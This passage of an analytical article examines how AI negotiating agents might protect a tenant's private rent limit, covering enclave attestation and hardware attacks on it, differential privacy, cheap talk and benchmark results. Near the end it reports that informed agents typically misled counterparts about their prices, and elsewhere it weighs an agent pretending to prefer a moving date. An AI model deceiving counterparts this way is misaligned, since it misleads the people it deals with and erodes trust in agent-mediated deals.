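|---|---|
| A statement that there was no sealed environment | 0.30 |
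| A statement that the agent was in one | 0.45 |
| The same statement, and a check that passed | 0.47 |
| The same statement, and a check that failed | 0.09 |

On average, an unsupported statement raised disclosure almost as much as one with a passing check, but models differed widely. The passing check raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 0.24 to 0.64 but lowered GPT-4o's by 0.53. No run took place in sealed hardware, and the statement came from the agent's own instructions, so a counterpart's claim might have less effect. Even so, it would be safer for ordinary software to verify the attestation and withhold Alice's files if verification fails, so that this check doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

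### Attacks on the hardware

With a garbled circuit, Alice has to trust the mathematics and the software. With secret sharing, she also has to trust the servers not to collude. With sealed hardware, she has to trust the chip's manufacturer and, as recent attacks show, anyone who can open the machine.

In one such attack, TEE.fail, researchers inserted a device between a server's memory and its motherboard and recorded the encrypted traffic, using equipment that cost less than $1,000 (The Hacker News, October 2025). According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attacker also has to compromise the core of the operating system, but the attack then takes about three minutes.

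*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and a related attack, Battering RAM, to the same weakness. The processors always encrypt identical data at the same memory address the same way, so an observer can recognise repeated values and work out secrets from them. Fixing this requires changing the processor itself. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix.

The most damaging secrets are the keys that sign attestations. An attacker who has one can make an unprotected machine pass as a sealed one. Alice's software would check the fingerprint, find nothing wrong and send her files to a computer the attacker can read. The researchers also used stolen keys to defeat the equivalent protection on Nvidia's graphics processors, which run most large models.

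Both attacks need physical access, so *TEE Anchor* treats machines in well-guarded data centres as safer. Alice should therefore prefer a mediator at a large cloud provider to one in the letting agency's office. But location does not protect against the attack described in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), which uses only software to extract a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors.

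### When the result reveals the inputs

A protocol can work perfectly and still reveal Alice's limit. Suppose it sets the rent halfway between her limit and the landlord's floor, and shows both sides only the result, $2,700. The landlord, whose floor was $2,400, can calculate that her limit is 2 × 2,700 − 2,400 = $3,000. Alice can work out the floor in the same way. The formula has already fixed this year's rent, but the landlord can use her limit when the lease comes up for renewal.

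The Danish auction largely avoided this problem because its single price combined about 1,200 bids, so Danisco could not infer a particular farmer's bid from it. In a negotiation between two parties, each knows its own input and can infer something about the other's from the result.

Halfway pricing also rewards false figures. If Alice enters $2,600 instead of $3,000, the rent falls from $2,700 to $2,500. If the landlord enters $2,800 instead of $2,400, the rent rises to $2,900. If both do this, the protocol finds no overlap, and they lose a deal worth $600 a month between them.

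A different function could reduce both problems. The proposed rent could come from a neutral source, such as an index of local rents, and the protocol would report only whether both sides accept it. If the index gives $2,700 and the answer is "yes", the landlord learns that Alice's limit is at least $2,700, which the signed lease would show anyway. Neither side can move the rent by lying. But if the index gave $3,100, the answer would be "no", even though a lower rent would have suited both sides. Better encryption would not change this trade-off, so how far any protocol can avoid it is a question for economic theory.

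### False inputs and repeated checks

A party can also enter false inputs to learn more. If the landlord's agent marks every hour as free, the list of shared hours will reveal all of Alice's free hours. Requiring proof that the entries match a real calendar would help, if the landlord keeps an accurate one. Reservation prices are harder to verify. A bank can certify Alice's income, but no record shows the most she would pay for this flat or the least the landlord would accept.

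An agent that lies in the overlap check can lose a good deal. Suppose the landlord's agent enters a floor of $2,900 instead of the real one, $2,400. If the answer is "yes", the agent learns that Alice can pay at least $2,900 and can refuse any lower rent. But if Alice's limit is $2,800, the answer is "no", and the landlord loses a tenant who could have paid $400 more than the real floor. This risk deters lying only if a "no" ends the negotiation.

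If the landlord's agent can try again, the risk disappears. It might at first believe that Alice's limit lies between $2,400 and $3,400. It enters $2,900 and gets a "yes", then $3,150 and gets a "no", then $3,025 and gets another "no". Each check reveals only a "yes" or "no", as the protocol guarantees, but each answer halves the range, so ten checks find the limit to within a dollar. Roy and Singh report 120 ms for one check, so ten would take 1.2 seconds.

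Alice's software can defend against repeated checks by allowing only one per flat and treating the answer as final. An agency with ten similar flats could still enter a different minimum price for each, so the software would also have to limit the number of checks per agency and recognise an agency that used another name.

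## Hiding the limit by randomising offers

Cryptography can hide Alice's $3,000 limit from the landlord, but if the agents then haggle over the rent, her agent's offers will still depend on her limit. An agent can decline a question or leave a fact out of a message, but it can't haggle without making offers. On the fourth view, it should therefore choose its offers partly at random, so that tenants with different limits make similar offers.

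*Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) gives an example about a health insurance premium that also applies to Alice's flat. Suppose her agent bids $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. The raises are $250 and $100, so the second is 40% of the first. If the pattern continues, the next raises will be $40, $16 and about $6, and the bids will level off at about $3,017. The landlord's agent has found Alice's limit to within $20 from her agent's bids alone.

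This reading depends on an assumption about how her agent concedes. A tenant with a limit of $3,200 who planned to stop early and hold out for a bargain could have made the same three bids.

### Reading a limit from concessions

Researchers have studied this problem since the late 1990s under the name *opponent modelling*. *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation* (Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2015) surveys the methods, which assume that negotiators stop conceding near their reservation price, usually as a deadline approaches.

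The oldest and most popular method, by Zeng and Sycara, uses Bayesian learning. The program lists possible limits, takes the probability of each from earlier negotiations and revises those probabilities after every offer. Suppose the landlord's agent assigns equal probabilities to Alice's limit being $3,000, $3,200 or $3,400, so its estimate is the average, $3,200. In its records, 30% of tenants with the lowest limit made a third bid of about $2,950, compared with 15% of those with the middle limit and 5% of those with the highest. If Alice makes that bid, the probabilities become 60%, 30% and 10%, and the estimate falls to $3,100.

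Hou's method instead fits curves to the offers. It assumes that the other side concedes according to the time left, its opponent's behaviour or its remaining resources, then finds which of these fits best and what limit the curve implies. Sim and colleagues assume that the other side concedes in a way that links its limit to its deadline, so a program can calculate one from the other. If Alice's agent conceded in this way, a landlord who learned when her lease ends could work out her limit from that date.

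Baarslag and colleagues note that all these methods handle a single issue, such as price, and need either data from similar negotiations or a good idea of the opponent's strategy. A letting agency that has faced the same negotiating software in thousands of deals could have both.

Language models seem to be worse at this than purpose-built programs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, had 13 models bargain with a simulated counterpart and report their estimates of its limit, urgency and attitude. Over ten rounds, the frontier models' combined error on the three estimates stayed flat or rose, although misjudged attitudes contributed more to it than misjudged limits. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the exact probabilities that the evidence supported closed only 1% of the gap between its earnings and those of a near-ideal bargainer, while telling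 it the hidden facts closed the whole gap. But the landlord's agent can run a program like Hou's instead of doing the statistics itself.

A readable pattern of concessions can also help the side making them, and random bids would obscure that pattern along with the limit. *The Impact of Concession Patterns on Negotiations* (Tey, Schaerer and colleagues, 2021) found in seven studies with 2,311 participants that people who received steadily shrinking concessions thought the other side was near its limit and made less ambitious counteroffers. In one comparison, reported in INSEAD Knowledge's *Negotiators Should Decrease Concessions Across Rounds*, buyers offered a seller $975 on average after moderately shrinking concessions and $909 after constant ones.

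### Differential privacy for a limit

*Differential privacy* began as a guarantee for databases. Two databases are neighbours if they differ in one person's record. A randomised program is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours *D* and *D′* and every set *S* of possible outputs,

Pr[output from *D* is in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[output from *D′* is in *S*] + δ

Rani replaces the databases with limits. Two limits are neighbours if they differ by no more than a chosen amount Δ, and the output is everything the counterpart can observe. If $3,000 and $2,900 are neighbours, then Alice's agent must be almost equally likely to make any given series of bids with either limit. ε sets how close the two probabilities must be, and δ allows for rare exceptions.

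When δ is zero, the bids can change the odds between two neighbouring limits by a factor of at most e^ε. The table applies this bound to a landlord's agent that starts out thinking the two limits are equally likely.

| ε | Largest change in the odds | Highest possible belief in the true limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 2.9 | 18 times | 95% |
| 38 | 30 million billion times | Practically 100% |

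The great attraction of this guarantee is that it holds against every guessing program, including ones that nobody has written yet.

Privacy losses add up across bids, so three bids with an ε of 1 each have a total ε of at most 3. If Alice's agent bids in the same way on ten of an agency's flats, the total can be ten times as high. Calculations on the noisy bids can't weaken the guarantee, as long as they don't use the private limit again.

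### Rani's mechanism

Rani's agent prepares each bid in three steps. It first plans a bid for round *t* out of *T* rounds,

*o*_t = *o*_1 + (θ − *o*_1) × (*t*/*T*)^α

where *o*_1 is a starting point, θ is the limit and α controls how early the agent concedes. If the counterpart hasn't accepted by the last round, the planned bid equals the limit.

The agent then adds a random amount from a bell curve centred on zero (*Gaussian noise*), with a standard deviation of

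σ_t = σ_max × (1 − *t*/*T*)^β

The noise is largest in the early rounds, when Rani expects bids to be most revealing, and shrinks as a deal gets closer. Finally, the agent *clips* the result by lowering any bid above the limit to the limit and raising any bid below a set minimum to that minimum.

The table shows how this might work for Alice, with three rounds, a starting point of $2,600, and α and β both equal to 1. The noise peaks at $150 and never falls below $30.

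| Round | Planned bid | Standard deviation | Random amount | Bid sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,733 | $100 | +$40 | $2,773 |
| 2 | $2,867 | $50 | −$60 | $2,807 |
| 3 | $3,000 | $30 | +$20 | $3,000 (clipped from $3,020) |

The raises are now $34 and $193, so a landlord's agent that looks for shrinking raises won't find them, but the last bid is exactly Alice's limit.

With these settings, the second bid would also be lower than the first about 12% of the time. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) reports that freight brokers take a retracted offer as a sign of bad faith, and a landlord might well do the same. The agent could avoid this by repeating its highest bid so far whenever a new one comes out lower. That would not weaken the guarantee, but Alice could not lower a bid that happened to come out high.

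### What the simulations found

Rani tested the mechanism on 3,000 simulated negotiations with limits between $2,000 and $8,000. Rani trained three kinds of program to guess the limit from bids without noise, then tested them on bids with a peak noise of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A guess counted as correct if it was within 0.05 of the true limit. Always guessing the middle of the scale would be correct about 10% of the time.

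| Guessing program | Correct without noise | Correct with noise |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (a series of decision trees, each correcting the last) | 81.7% | 38.5% |
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 83.3% | 40.2% |
| Neural network | 83.0% | 32.5% |

The noise therefore cut accuracy by about half, but the programs still did three to four times as well as the naive guess. The share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 97.0% to 90.4%, and negotiations took 1.43 times as long.

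The scale appears to cover the $6,000 between the lowest and highest limits. If so, a "correct" guess could be off by $300 in either direction. That margin is as wide as the whole range Alice and her landlord are bargaining over, so these figures don't show whether noise would protect her last $100.

These programs had not been trained on noisy bids, whereas a real counterpart would soon collect some. Rani therefore tested a neural network that adapted to the noise, and its accuracy rose only from 32.5% to 34.1%. Rani takes this small gain as evidence that the mechanism is robust. But the random forest had reached 40.2% without adapting, so the adaptive test left out the most accurate program. Retraining the random forest on noisy bids would be a harder test.

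Randomising offers can raise the price a buyer pays. Rani reports that a measure called "Nash surplus" rose from 0.890 to 0.908 and treats this as a small gain, but the measure is the final price divided by the agent's limit, so a rise is a loss for a buyer. With the same ratios, Alice would pay $2,724 a month with the noise and $2,670 without it. This is probably because a seller can accept bids that are high by chance and refuse those that are low.

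More noise gives more privacy but a worse price. With a peak noise of 1, as wide as the whole scale, the three programs were correct 26.5% of the time on average, and the ratio of price to limit rose to 0.954. Alice would then pay $2,862 in rent, $192 more than without noise. A landlord who knew her limit could cost her at most $290 a month compared with an even split, so the noise would cost her about two-thirds of the most she could lose from the leak.

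### Auditing the guarantee

Rani also gives a proof that the mechanism is differentially private. Its formula for the privacy loss in each round is ε_t = Δ/σ_t, and the total loss is the sum over the rounds. The main experiment used three rounds, a peak noise of 0.25, a minimum noise of 0.05 and a Δ of 1. Rani doesn't state the value of β, but if the noise falls in a straight line (β = 1), the losses are as follows.

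| Round | Noise | Cost (ε) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.083 | 12 |
| 3 | 0.05 (the minimum) | 20 |
| Total | | 38 |

An ε of 38 would let a landlord become practically certain of the limit, so it guarantees almost no privacy. Rani acknowledges that the total may be large and relies on the measured fall in guessing accuracy as practical evidence. That is reasonable, but it gives up the main advantage of differential privacy, which is that nobody has to guess what programs an opponent might use.

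Part of the problem is that setting Δ to 1 makes every pair of limits on the scale neighbours, which is a very demanding standard. Alice might be content to hide the difference between $3,000 and $2,900. In the worked example above, the noise is proportional to a scale of $600, so the total ε for limits $100 apart is about 6.3, which still allows the odds to change by a factor of more than 500. Getting the total down to 1 would take noise with a standard deviation of $300 in each of the three rounds, which would make the bids too random to be much of a strategy when there is only $600 to bargain over.

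Even these figures are too low, because the formula omits part of the standard result. *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (Balle and Wang, 2018) gives that result as σ = Δ × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) ÷ ε, for ε below 1. With a δ of one in 100,000, the missing square root is about 4.8. Including it would raise the three values of ε to about 29, 58 and 97, far outside the range in which the result holds. *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2019) proves that the classical formula fails when ε is large and lists many papers that misuse it in this way. The total of 38 is therefore not a valid upper bound on the leak.

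A separate problem is that the experiments clip bids at the private limit, while Rani's theorem assumes clipping at a public ceiling no lower than the limit. In the last round the planned bid equals the limit, so the random amount pushes it over about half the time, and the agent then bids the limit exactly. Alice's agent would therefore make a final bid of exactly $3,000 about half the time if her limit were $3,000, but never if it were $2,900. No value of ε can account for a difference between one half and zero, so δ would have to be about 0.5, which is far too high for a "rare exception".

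Rani recommends a public ceiling for real use. If that ceiling were $3,400, though, Alice's agent could bid $3,020, which is above her limit. If the landlord accepted, Alice would have to pay more than her limit or back out. The agent could make this unlikely by planning to stop well below her limit, but it would then lose some flats she could afford.

The mechanism also leaves the timing of the bids alone, although Rani lists response times among the things an observer can use.

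### Why a two-party deal resists the guarantee

A better mechanism could fix some of these faults, but not all of them, because the landlord has to find out whether there is a deal. Suppose that the landlord's floor were $2,950 instead of $2,400. A competent pair of agents might then reach a deal 90% of the time if Alice's limit is $3,000, and only 5% of the time, by mistake, if it is $2,900. If these two limits are neighbours, the definition requires

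0.90 ≤ e^ε × 0.05 + δ

If δ is negligible, e^ε must be at least 18, so ε must be at least ln 18, or about 2.9. A landlord's agent that began with even odds would be 95% sure of the higher limit once the deal was made. Making the bids more random can't lower this figure unless it also makes the agents worse at telling good deals from bad ones.

Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2014), in *Private Pareto Optimal Exchange*, give the general form of this limit. If the correct answer depends on a private yes-or-no fact, no (ε, δ)-differentially private mechanism can be right in both cases with a probability above

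(e^ε + δ) ÷ (e^ε + 1)

When δ is zero, this equals the landlord's highest possible belief in the earlier table, which is 73% at an ε of 1. A protocol with that guarantee must either miss at least 27% of the deals Alice could afford or agree to at least 27% of those she couldn't.

If the agent must never exceed her limit, a deal at $2,950 has zero probability when the limit is $2,900. If the same deal has a positive probability when the limit is $3,000, differential privacy cannot hold for any finite ε unless δ is at least as large as that probability.

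The agents could soften the bound by making the chance of a deal rise gradually with Alice's limit. If that chance rose from 5% to 90% across a $1,000 range of limits, ε for each $100 step could be as low as about 0.4. But whether Alice got a flat she could afford would then often depend on luck.

With the landlord's floor at $2,400, limits of $2,900 and $3,000 would lead to a deal equally often, so a deal would not show which of the two Alice has. But Alice's agent doesn't know the floor, and the guarantee has to hold for any floor the landlord might have.

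The landlord's floor deserves protection too. Under the definition in *On the Complexity of Two-Party Differential Privacy* (2021), everything each party sees must be a differentially private function of the other's input. This can make even simple joint statistics inaccurate. Suppose two parties each hold a list of *n* yes-or-no entries and want to count the places where the lists differ. *Quantum Advantage for Two-Party Differential Privacy* (2026) cites a result by McGregor and colleagues that, for suitable fixed values of ε, the error must grow at least in proportion to √*n*. A trusted third party that held both lists could give a much more accurate answer. Secure multi-party computation can replace that third party if the observers have limited computing power. However, the landlord still has to learn the result.

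### Why large markets are easier

Differential privacy works better when many people trade at once. *Mechanism Design in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2012) introduced a weaker version, *joint differential privacy*, for programs that give each participant a separate result. Alice's own result may depend heavily on her private data, but everyone else's combined results may depend on it only slightly. This protects her even if all the others share their results with each other. The method suits games with many players, where no one person has much effect on anyone else.

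Hsu, Huang and colleagues (2013), in *Private Matchings and Allocations*, applied this to sharing out goods among buyers. Ordinary differential privacy can't work here, because a good allocation gives people what they want, and what they want is the secret. With joint differential privacy, a company with many identical flats of each type could proceed as follows:

1. Each type of flat starts at a price of zero, and tenants without a flat bid for the type they like best at current prices.
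2. Prices rise with the number of bids, but the program publishes only noisy counts, so one tenant's bids barely affect what others see.
3. Each tenant works out from the public prices and its own preferences which flat it has won.

The prices only coordinate the choices, and no one has to pay them. The program also stops early, which limits the number of bids it has to hide for each tenant.

The method needs many copies of each good. If values run from 0 to 1 and the company accepts an average loss of α per tenant, the required number of copies grows roughly as 1/(α³ε). For a loss of 0.1 and an ε of 1, that is about 1,000 flats of each type, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Hsu and colleagues prove that with only a few copies, no jointly private method can come close to the best allocation.

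Alice is negotiating over one flat, and the landlord is the only other participant. The landlord's result contains the same information as hers, namely whether she took the flat and at what rent. Leaving her own result out of the guarantee therefore doesn't help her, and the bound of 2.9 still applies.

Markets with many buyers and many sellers can also hide individual limits. *Differentially Private Call Auctions and Market Impact* (2020) designs auctions for shares in which everyone trades at a single noisy price. Because of the noise, the numbers of shares bought and sold may not match. The auctioneer then has to hold the difference, and a negotiation over one flat has no auctioneer to do this.

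Having many participants is not always enough, either. Kannan and colleagues studied exchanges without money, such as those that match kidney donors with patients. A trader who accepts a swap shows that they prefer what they received to what they gave up. They prove that an exchange that never leaves anyone worse off cannot be nearly efficient, even under joint differential privacy. In a large market, such an exchange can be nearly efficient only under a still weaker guarantee, which protects each trader from any other single trader but not from a group that pools its information.

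Differential privacy could still protect Alice after she has signed. A broker might use records of what past buyers and sellers were willing to pay or accept to set prices for new customers. *Private Learning in Bilateral Trade* (Di Gregorio, Fusco and colleagues, 2026) notes that with current learning methods, an outsider can easily recover some of those records from the resulting pricing rule. It shows how to learn a price to offer both sides while limiting the influence of any one record, provided that the valuations aren't too concentrated around particular figures. Again ignoring constants and logarithms, the broker needs on the order of 400 records even without privacy to come within 0.05 of the best achievable gains on a scale from 0 to 1, and an ε of 1 adds only about 20 more. Later customers would then learn very little about Alice's limit from the prices they saw, but her own landlord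 would already have seen her bids.

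## Disclosing facts when it serves the principal

The first four views treat a disclosure as a loss to prevent. On the fifth, strategic view, a private fact is also something that Alice's agent can trade. For example, if the agent reveals that Alice hopes to stay for five years, the landlord might accept a lower rent to save the cost of finding new tenants. If the agent withheld her plans, which she has no reason to hide, she could end up paying more rent.

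### Trading the rent against the moving date

The case for disclosure is clearest when the parties are negotiating more than one thing. Suppose Alice could move in at the start of next month or a month later. The later date would cost her $1,200 for storage and a temporary room, which is $100 a month over a one-year lease. The landlord slightly prefers the later date because the current tenant is willing to stay and pay rent for another month, and wants $360 to leave early. That is $30 a month over Alice's lease.

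| | Start of next month | A month later |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's limit | $3,000 | $2,900 |
| Landlord's floor | $2,400 | $2,370 |
| Monthly gain to divide | $600 | $530 |

If the agents discuss only the rent, they might accept the landlord's date and settle on $2,700. Alice then gains $200 a month compared with walking away, and the landlord gains $330. If her agent also says that the earlier date matters more to her than a small difference in rent, the landlord's agent can offer that date for $2,750, which raises Alice's gain to $250 and the landlord's to $350. Any rent increase between $30 and $100 would leave both better off.

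Revealing Alice's $3,000 limit would not increase the $600 gain from the earlier date. It would only help the landlord take more of that gain. Revealing the exact value she puts on the date is also dangerous, because a landlord who knew that the delay would cost her $100 a month could charge $99 for avoiding it. Alice's agent should therefore say which issue matters more to her but not by how much, and it need not mention that her lease is ending.

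*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which human negotiators routinely failed to find such trades, even when both sides were trying to cooperate.

### Why the landlord might believe her

A statement about priorities helps only if the other side believes it. Economists call a free and unverifiable statement *cheap talk*. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model, in which a sender who knows something that a receiver doesn't sends a message, and the receiver then makes a decision that affects them both. Crawford and Sobel proved that if their interests differ somewhat, the sender can credibly report only a range that contains the truth. The closer their interests are, the more informative the messages can be.

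Suppose the landlord wants to finish repairs on the day Alice needs the flat, which is equally likely to be any of the next 40 days. Alice wants them finished four days earlier, to be safe. She can't credibly name a day, because the landlord's agent would expect her to name one too early and would correct for it. If both sides dislike large misses much more than small ones (the loss grows with the square of the error), she can credibly say only whether she needs the flat in the first 28 days or the last 12. The landlord would then aim for day 14 or day 34. A tenant who needed the flat on day 28 would want it ready on day 24, which is equally far from day 14 and day 34, so no tenant has a reason to give the wrong range. If Alice wanted a margin of ten days or more, even this rough message would not be credible.

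MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* explains that talk conveys nothing useful when the two sides' interests are directly opposed. A claim that Alice can't pay more than $2,600 is close to this case, because tenants who could pay far more have the same reason to make it. The claim may still carry a little information, since a tenant who understates her limit by too much can lose the flat.

Her statement about the moving date is more believable, because a tenant who didn't care about the date would gain nothing by offering to pay more for it. But if the landlord had also preferred the earlier date, Alice's agent could have pretended to want the later one and then demanded a lower rent for accepting the earlier one. So how far the landlord can trust a stated priority depends on what the speaker could gain by misstating it.

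*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but not lie about it. A certified proof of income works this way. But once applicants with high incomes start to provide one, the landlord will suspect that anyone who stays silent earns less, so a voluntary disclosure can become hard to refuse.

### Why no protocol secures every worthwhile deal

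Alice would not need to bluff about her limit if a protocol rewarded both sides for entering their true figures. Setting the rent halfway between the two figures doesn't do this, because each side can get a better rent by lying. A protocol could instead charge Alice the landlord's floor of $2,400 and pay the landlord Alice's limit of $3,000. Neither side could then change their own price by lying, and a lie could only lose them a good deal or commit them to a bad one. But somebody else would have to contribute the $600 difference every month.

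Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no cleverer scheme avoids this problem. Their theorem concerns one buyer, one seller and one object, and has these conditions:

- Each side knows its own value for the object but knows only the range and probabilities of the other's.
- The two values are independent, and their ranges overlap, so a worthwhile deal is possible but not certain.
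- Taking part is voluntary, so each side must expect to do at least as well as by walking away.
- The scheme pays for itself, without money from outside.

Under these conditions, no scheme can both make honesty the best strategy and ensure a sale whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

The loss can be substantial. Suppose Alice's limit and the landlord's floor are each equally likely to be anywhere from $2,400 to $3,400. The best possible scheme then produces a deal only when the limit exceeds the floor by at least $250. It misses about 44% of worthwhile deals, although these are the smallest and account for only 16% of the possible gains. Alice and the landlord would still reach a deal, but if the landlord's floor were $2,800 instead of $2,400, they would lose a deal worth $200 a month.

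The theorem does not apply when a deal is certain to be worthwhile. If every tenant would pay at least $2,800 and every landlord would accept it, a fixed rent of $2,800 would always work. The theorem also assumes that an extra dollar matters equally to a person at any price. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that without this assumption, two parties can trade efficiently if they are sufficiently averse to risk or if paying more makes each further dollar matter enough. The assumption is doubtful in Alice's case, since rent takes up a large part of many tenants' income.

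Keeping reservation prices secret can therefore make the two sides miss deals, and no encryption would prevent that. Alice and the landlord would save the small deals if both revealed their limits. But this doesn't give Alice a reason to reveal hers alone, because the landlord would then get most of the gain.

### How much value agents leave behind

Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, published in May 2026, tests whether agents get good results for their users. In one part, an agent buys a product from a seller whose first price is above the buyer's limit. In the other, it schedules a meeting with someone whose preferences are the reverse of its user's. Gemini 3 Flash always plays the other side, and each task lasts at most ten rounds. For a purchase, the score is the share of the available gain that the buyer gets:

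score = (limit − price) ÷ (limit − floor)

Alice would score 0.5 at a rent of $2,700 and 0 at $3,000. The four models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, nearly always completed the purchase but scored at or near zero. They averaged less than 0.5 on scheduling. Instructions to consult every source and push for the best outcome raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.12 on purchases and 0.21 on scheduling, but hardly helped GPT-4.1.

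A second measure compares each of the agent's steps with what a simple, competent negotiator would have done. By this measure, GPT-4.1 was both careless and unsuccessful in 95% of purchases. The other three models bargained diligently in roughly 90% of purchases but still got poor prices. Microsoft reports no score for disclosure, so the results don't show whether these agents revealed their limits or conceded too much.

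Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, trained a small model with 4 billion parameters to bargain better and checked the transcripts for leaks. Their method, SocialRL, covers six tasks, including both from Microsoft's benchmark, and rewards only the final outcome. For the two price-only tasks, the model first imitated example negotiations and then improved through reinforcement learning.

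In one of these tasks, based on Craigslist listings, the buyer has a private target price. The model opened below its target in 3% of negotiations before training and in 78% afterwards. In one pair of examples, the listing price was $275 and the target was $209. The untrained buyer opened at $209 and paid $275, while the trained one opened at $150 and paid $190.

Training also reduced leaks. On the Craigslist task, the share of the model's messages that mentioned its target fell from 52.7% before training to 1.0% after the imitation stage. On Microsoft's purchasing task, the untrained model revealed its limit or budget in 62% of its opening messages, and training almost eliminated this. The model's average score on that task rose from 0.17 to 0.84.

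Rewarding an agent for good deals may not be enough to teach it discretion. On the Craigslist task, imitation alone had already raised the share of low openings to 71%, so much of the improvement came from the examples. A reward based on price also gives an agent no reason to hide facts that don't affect the price, such as the flatmate's credit record.

The scores also depend heavily on the test. GPT-4.1 scored 0.80 on SocialRL's version of the purchasing task, although Microsoft had reported results near zero, and Hua and colleagues do not explain the difference. The trained buyer's average opening offer on that task was 36% of its limit. For Alice, that would be an offer of $1,083, and a landlord with other applicants might not reply.

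Another task resembles the trade between rent and moving date. A worker and a recruiter negotiate salary, holidays, position, workplace and company, and usually care most about different issues. Training raised the model's score from 0.48 to 0.59, about the same as GPT-5.2's, and the worker got its preferred workplace in about 70% of agreements, up from 39%. Hua and colleagues do not report how often the agents revealed their priorities, but in a similar task about camping supplies, a trained agent announced that it needed "at least 2 food packages", a firm demand that also disclosed what mattered to it.

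When price is the only issue, firmness seems to work well without much disclosure. In 15,000 negotiations among five frontier models, Bergemann and colleagues found that the most successful model opened aggressively, conceded gradually and was patient. It got the largest share of the gains and the most deals. Buyers that conceded quickly did worst on both measures.

Agents also spend a lot of time searching for good terms. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over the quantity and total payment in a supply contract, where only the buyer knew demand. The agents agreed 98.9% of the time but took an average of about three rounds, against 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark. If delay is costly, this wastes 21% to 34% of the possible gains. The benchmark buyer also has private information, so the extra delay comes from how the agents bargained rather than from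 private information alone.

### What the other side does with the information

In *Used Car Salesbots*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) tested what happens when one side knows the other's reservation price. Their agents negotiated over cheap goods such as rice and soap for at most six rounds. In each round, both sides sent a message and named a price at the same time. Once the buyer's price reached the seller's, they traded at the midpoint of the two prices. The same model played both roles. The table shows the buyer's average share of the possible gains, counting failed negotiations as zero.

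| Model | Neither side knows the other's price | Only the seller knows both |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 49% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44% | 59% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40% | 58% |

The right-hand column corresponds to a landlord who has discovered Alice's limit. Contrary to the usual theory, buyers did better when the seller knew their limit. Agents that didn't know the other side's limit made bold opening offers, and about two thirds of these were beyond what the other side could accept. Informed agents opened more softly and conceded more. They seemed to settle because they knew a deal was possible, even though they could have pressed their advantage.

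Alice may face a tougher opponent. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, to make as much profit as possible as an informed seller. Against an untrained buyer, the training raised the price by 35% or 47% of the range between the two reservation prices, depending on the algorithm. With the more aggressive version, the average price slightly exceeded the buyer's limit. In Alice's case, that would be a rent of about $3,015.

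The experiment also differs from Alice's negotiation in that every possible buyer's limit was above every possible seller's floor, so a deal was always worthwhile and the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem did not apply. An uninformed buyer could therefore bargain hard without worrying that no deal existed.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues measured agents' honesty but did not count their disclosures. GPT-5.2 rated what agents said about their own reservation prices on a scale from 0 (outright lies) through 2 (withholding information without lying) to 4 (fully open, even to their own disadvantage). Informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, so they typically misled the other side instead of keeping quiet. Uninformed agents were somewhat too trusting. Another judge, GLM 5.2, ranked the experiments in nearly the same order but drew the line between misleading statements and lies differently.

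*Who Should Know What* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether agents should share priorities but not exact values. In its main trading experiment, two copies of a model exchanged two kinds of goods. At the first of three levels of information, each agent knew only its own values. At the second, it also knew how the other agent ranked the goods, and at the third, it also knew the other's exact values. The researchers ran 90 markets for each of ten models at each level.

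Replacing rankings with exact values reduced GPT-6 Sol's total gains from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum, but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72.1% to 85.6%. With exact values, GPT-6 Sol made more counteroffers that increased its own gain while shrinking the total. In markets where the second agent had more opportunity to do this, that agent gained 11.1 percentage points and the other lost 22.5. For Claude Sonnet 5, the extra detail helped it find better trades. With ten kinds of goods to exchange, nine of the ten models did better with exact values than with rankings. Disclosing which issue matters more, but not by how much, is therefore sensible when negotiating a rent and a moving date, but it may be too cautious for a complicated contract.

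Erdogan and colleagues also had agents bargain over a single price. In the shortest version, one agent made an offer and the other could only accept or refuse. When the seller made the offer, all ten models earned more as sellers if they knew the buyer's value than if both sides knew only whether a deal was possible. When the buyer made the offer, nine of the ten models earned the same or less as sellers with that knowledge. Knowing Alice's limit therefore helps a landlord most when the landlord can make a final offer.

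Erdogan and colleagues chose what to tell each agent, and everything they told it was true. The agents could reveal more in conversation, but the researchers did not score those disclosures. The results show how agents use information about each other, but not whether Alice's agent would choose the right facts to reveal.

### Costs outside the deal

An agent can't take back a fact it has disclosed, whereas an offer lapses if the landlord refuses it. The landlord can use the fact when the lease comes up for renewal or pass it to another agency. Microsoft's benchmark can't measure such harm because it treats every task as a separate encounter. An agent that got Alice a low rent by talking about her pregnancy would score the same as one that got it without mentioning her pregnancy.

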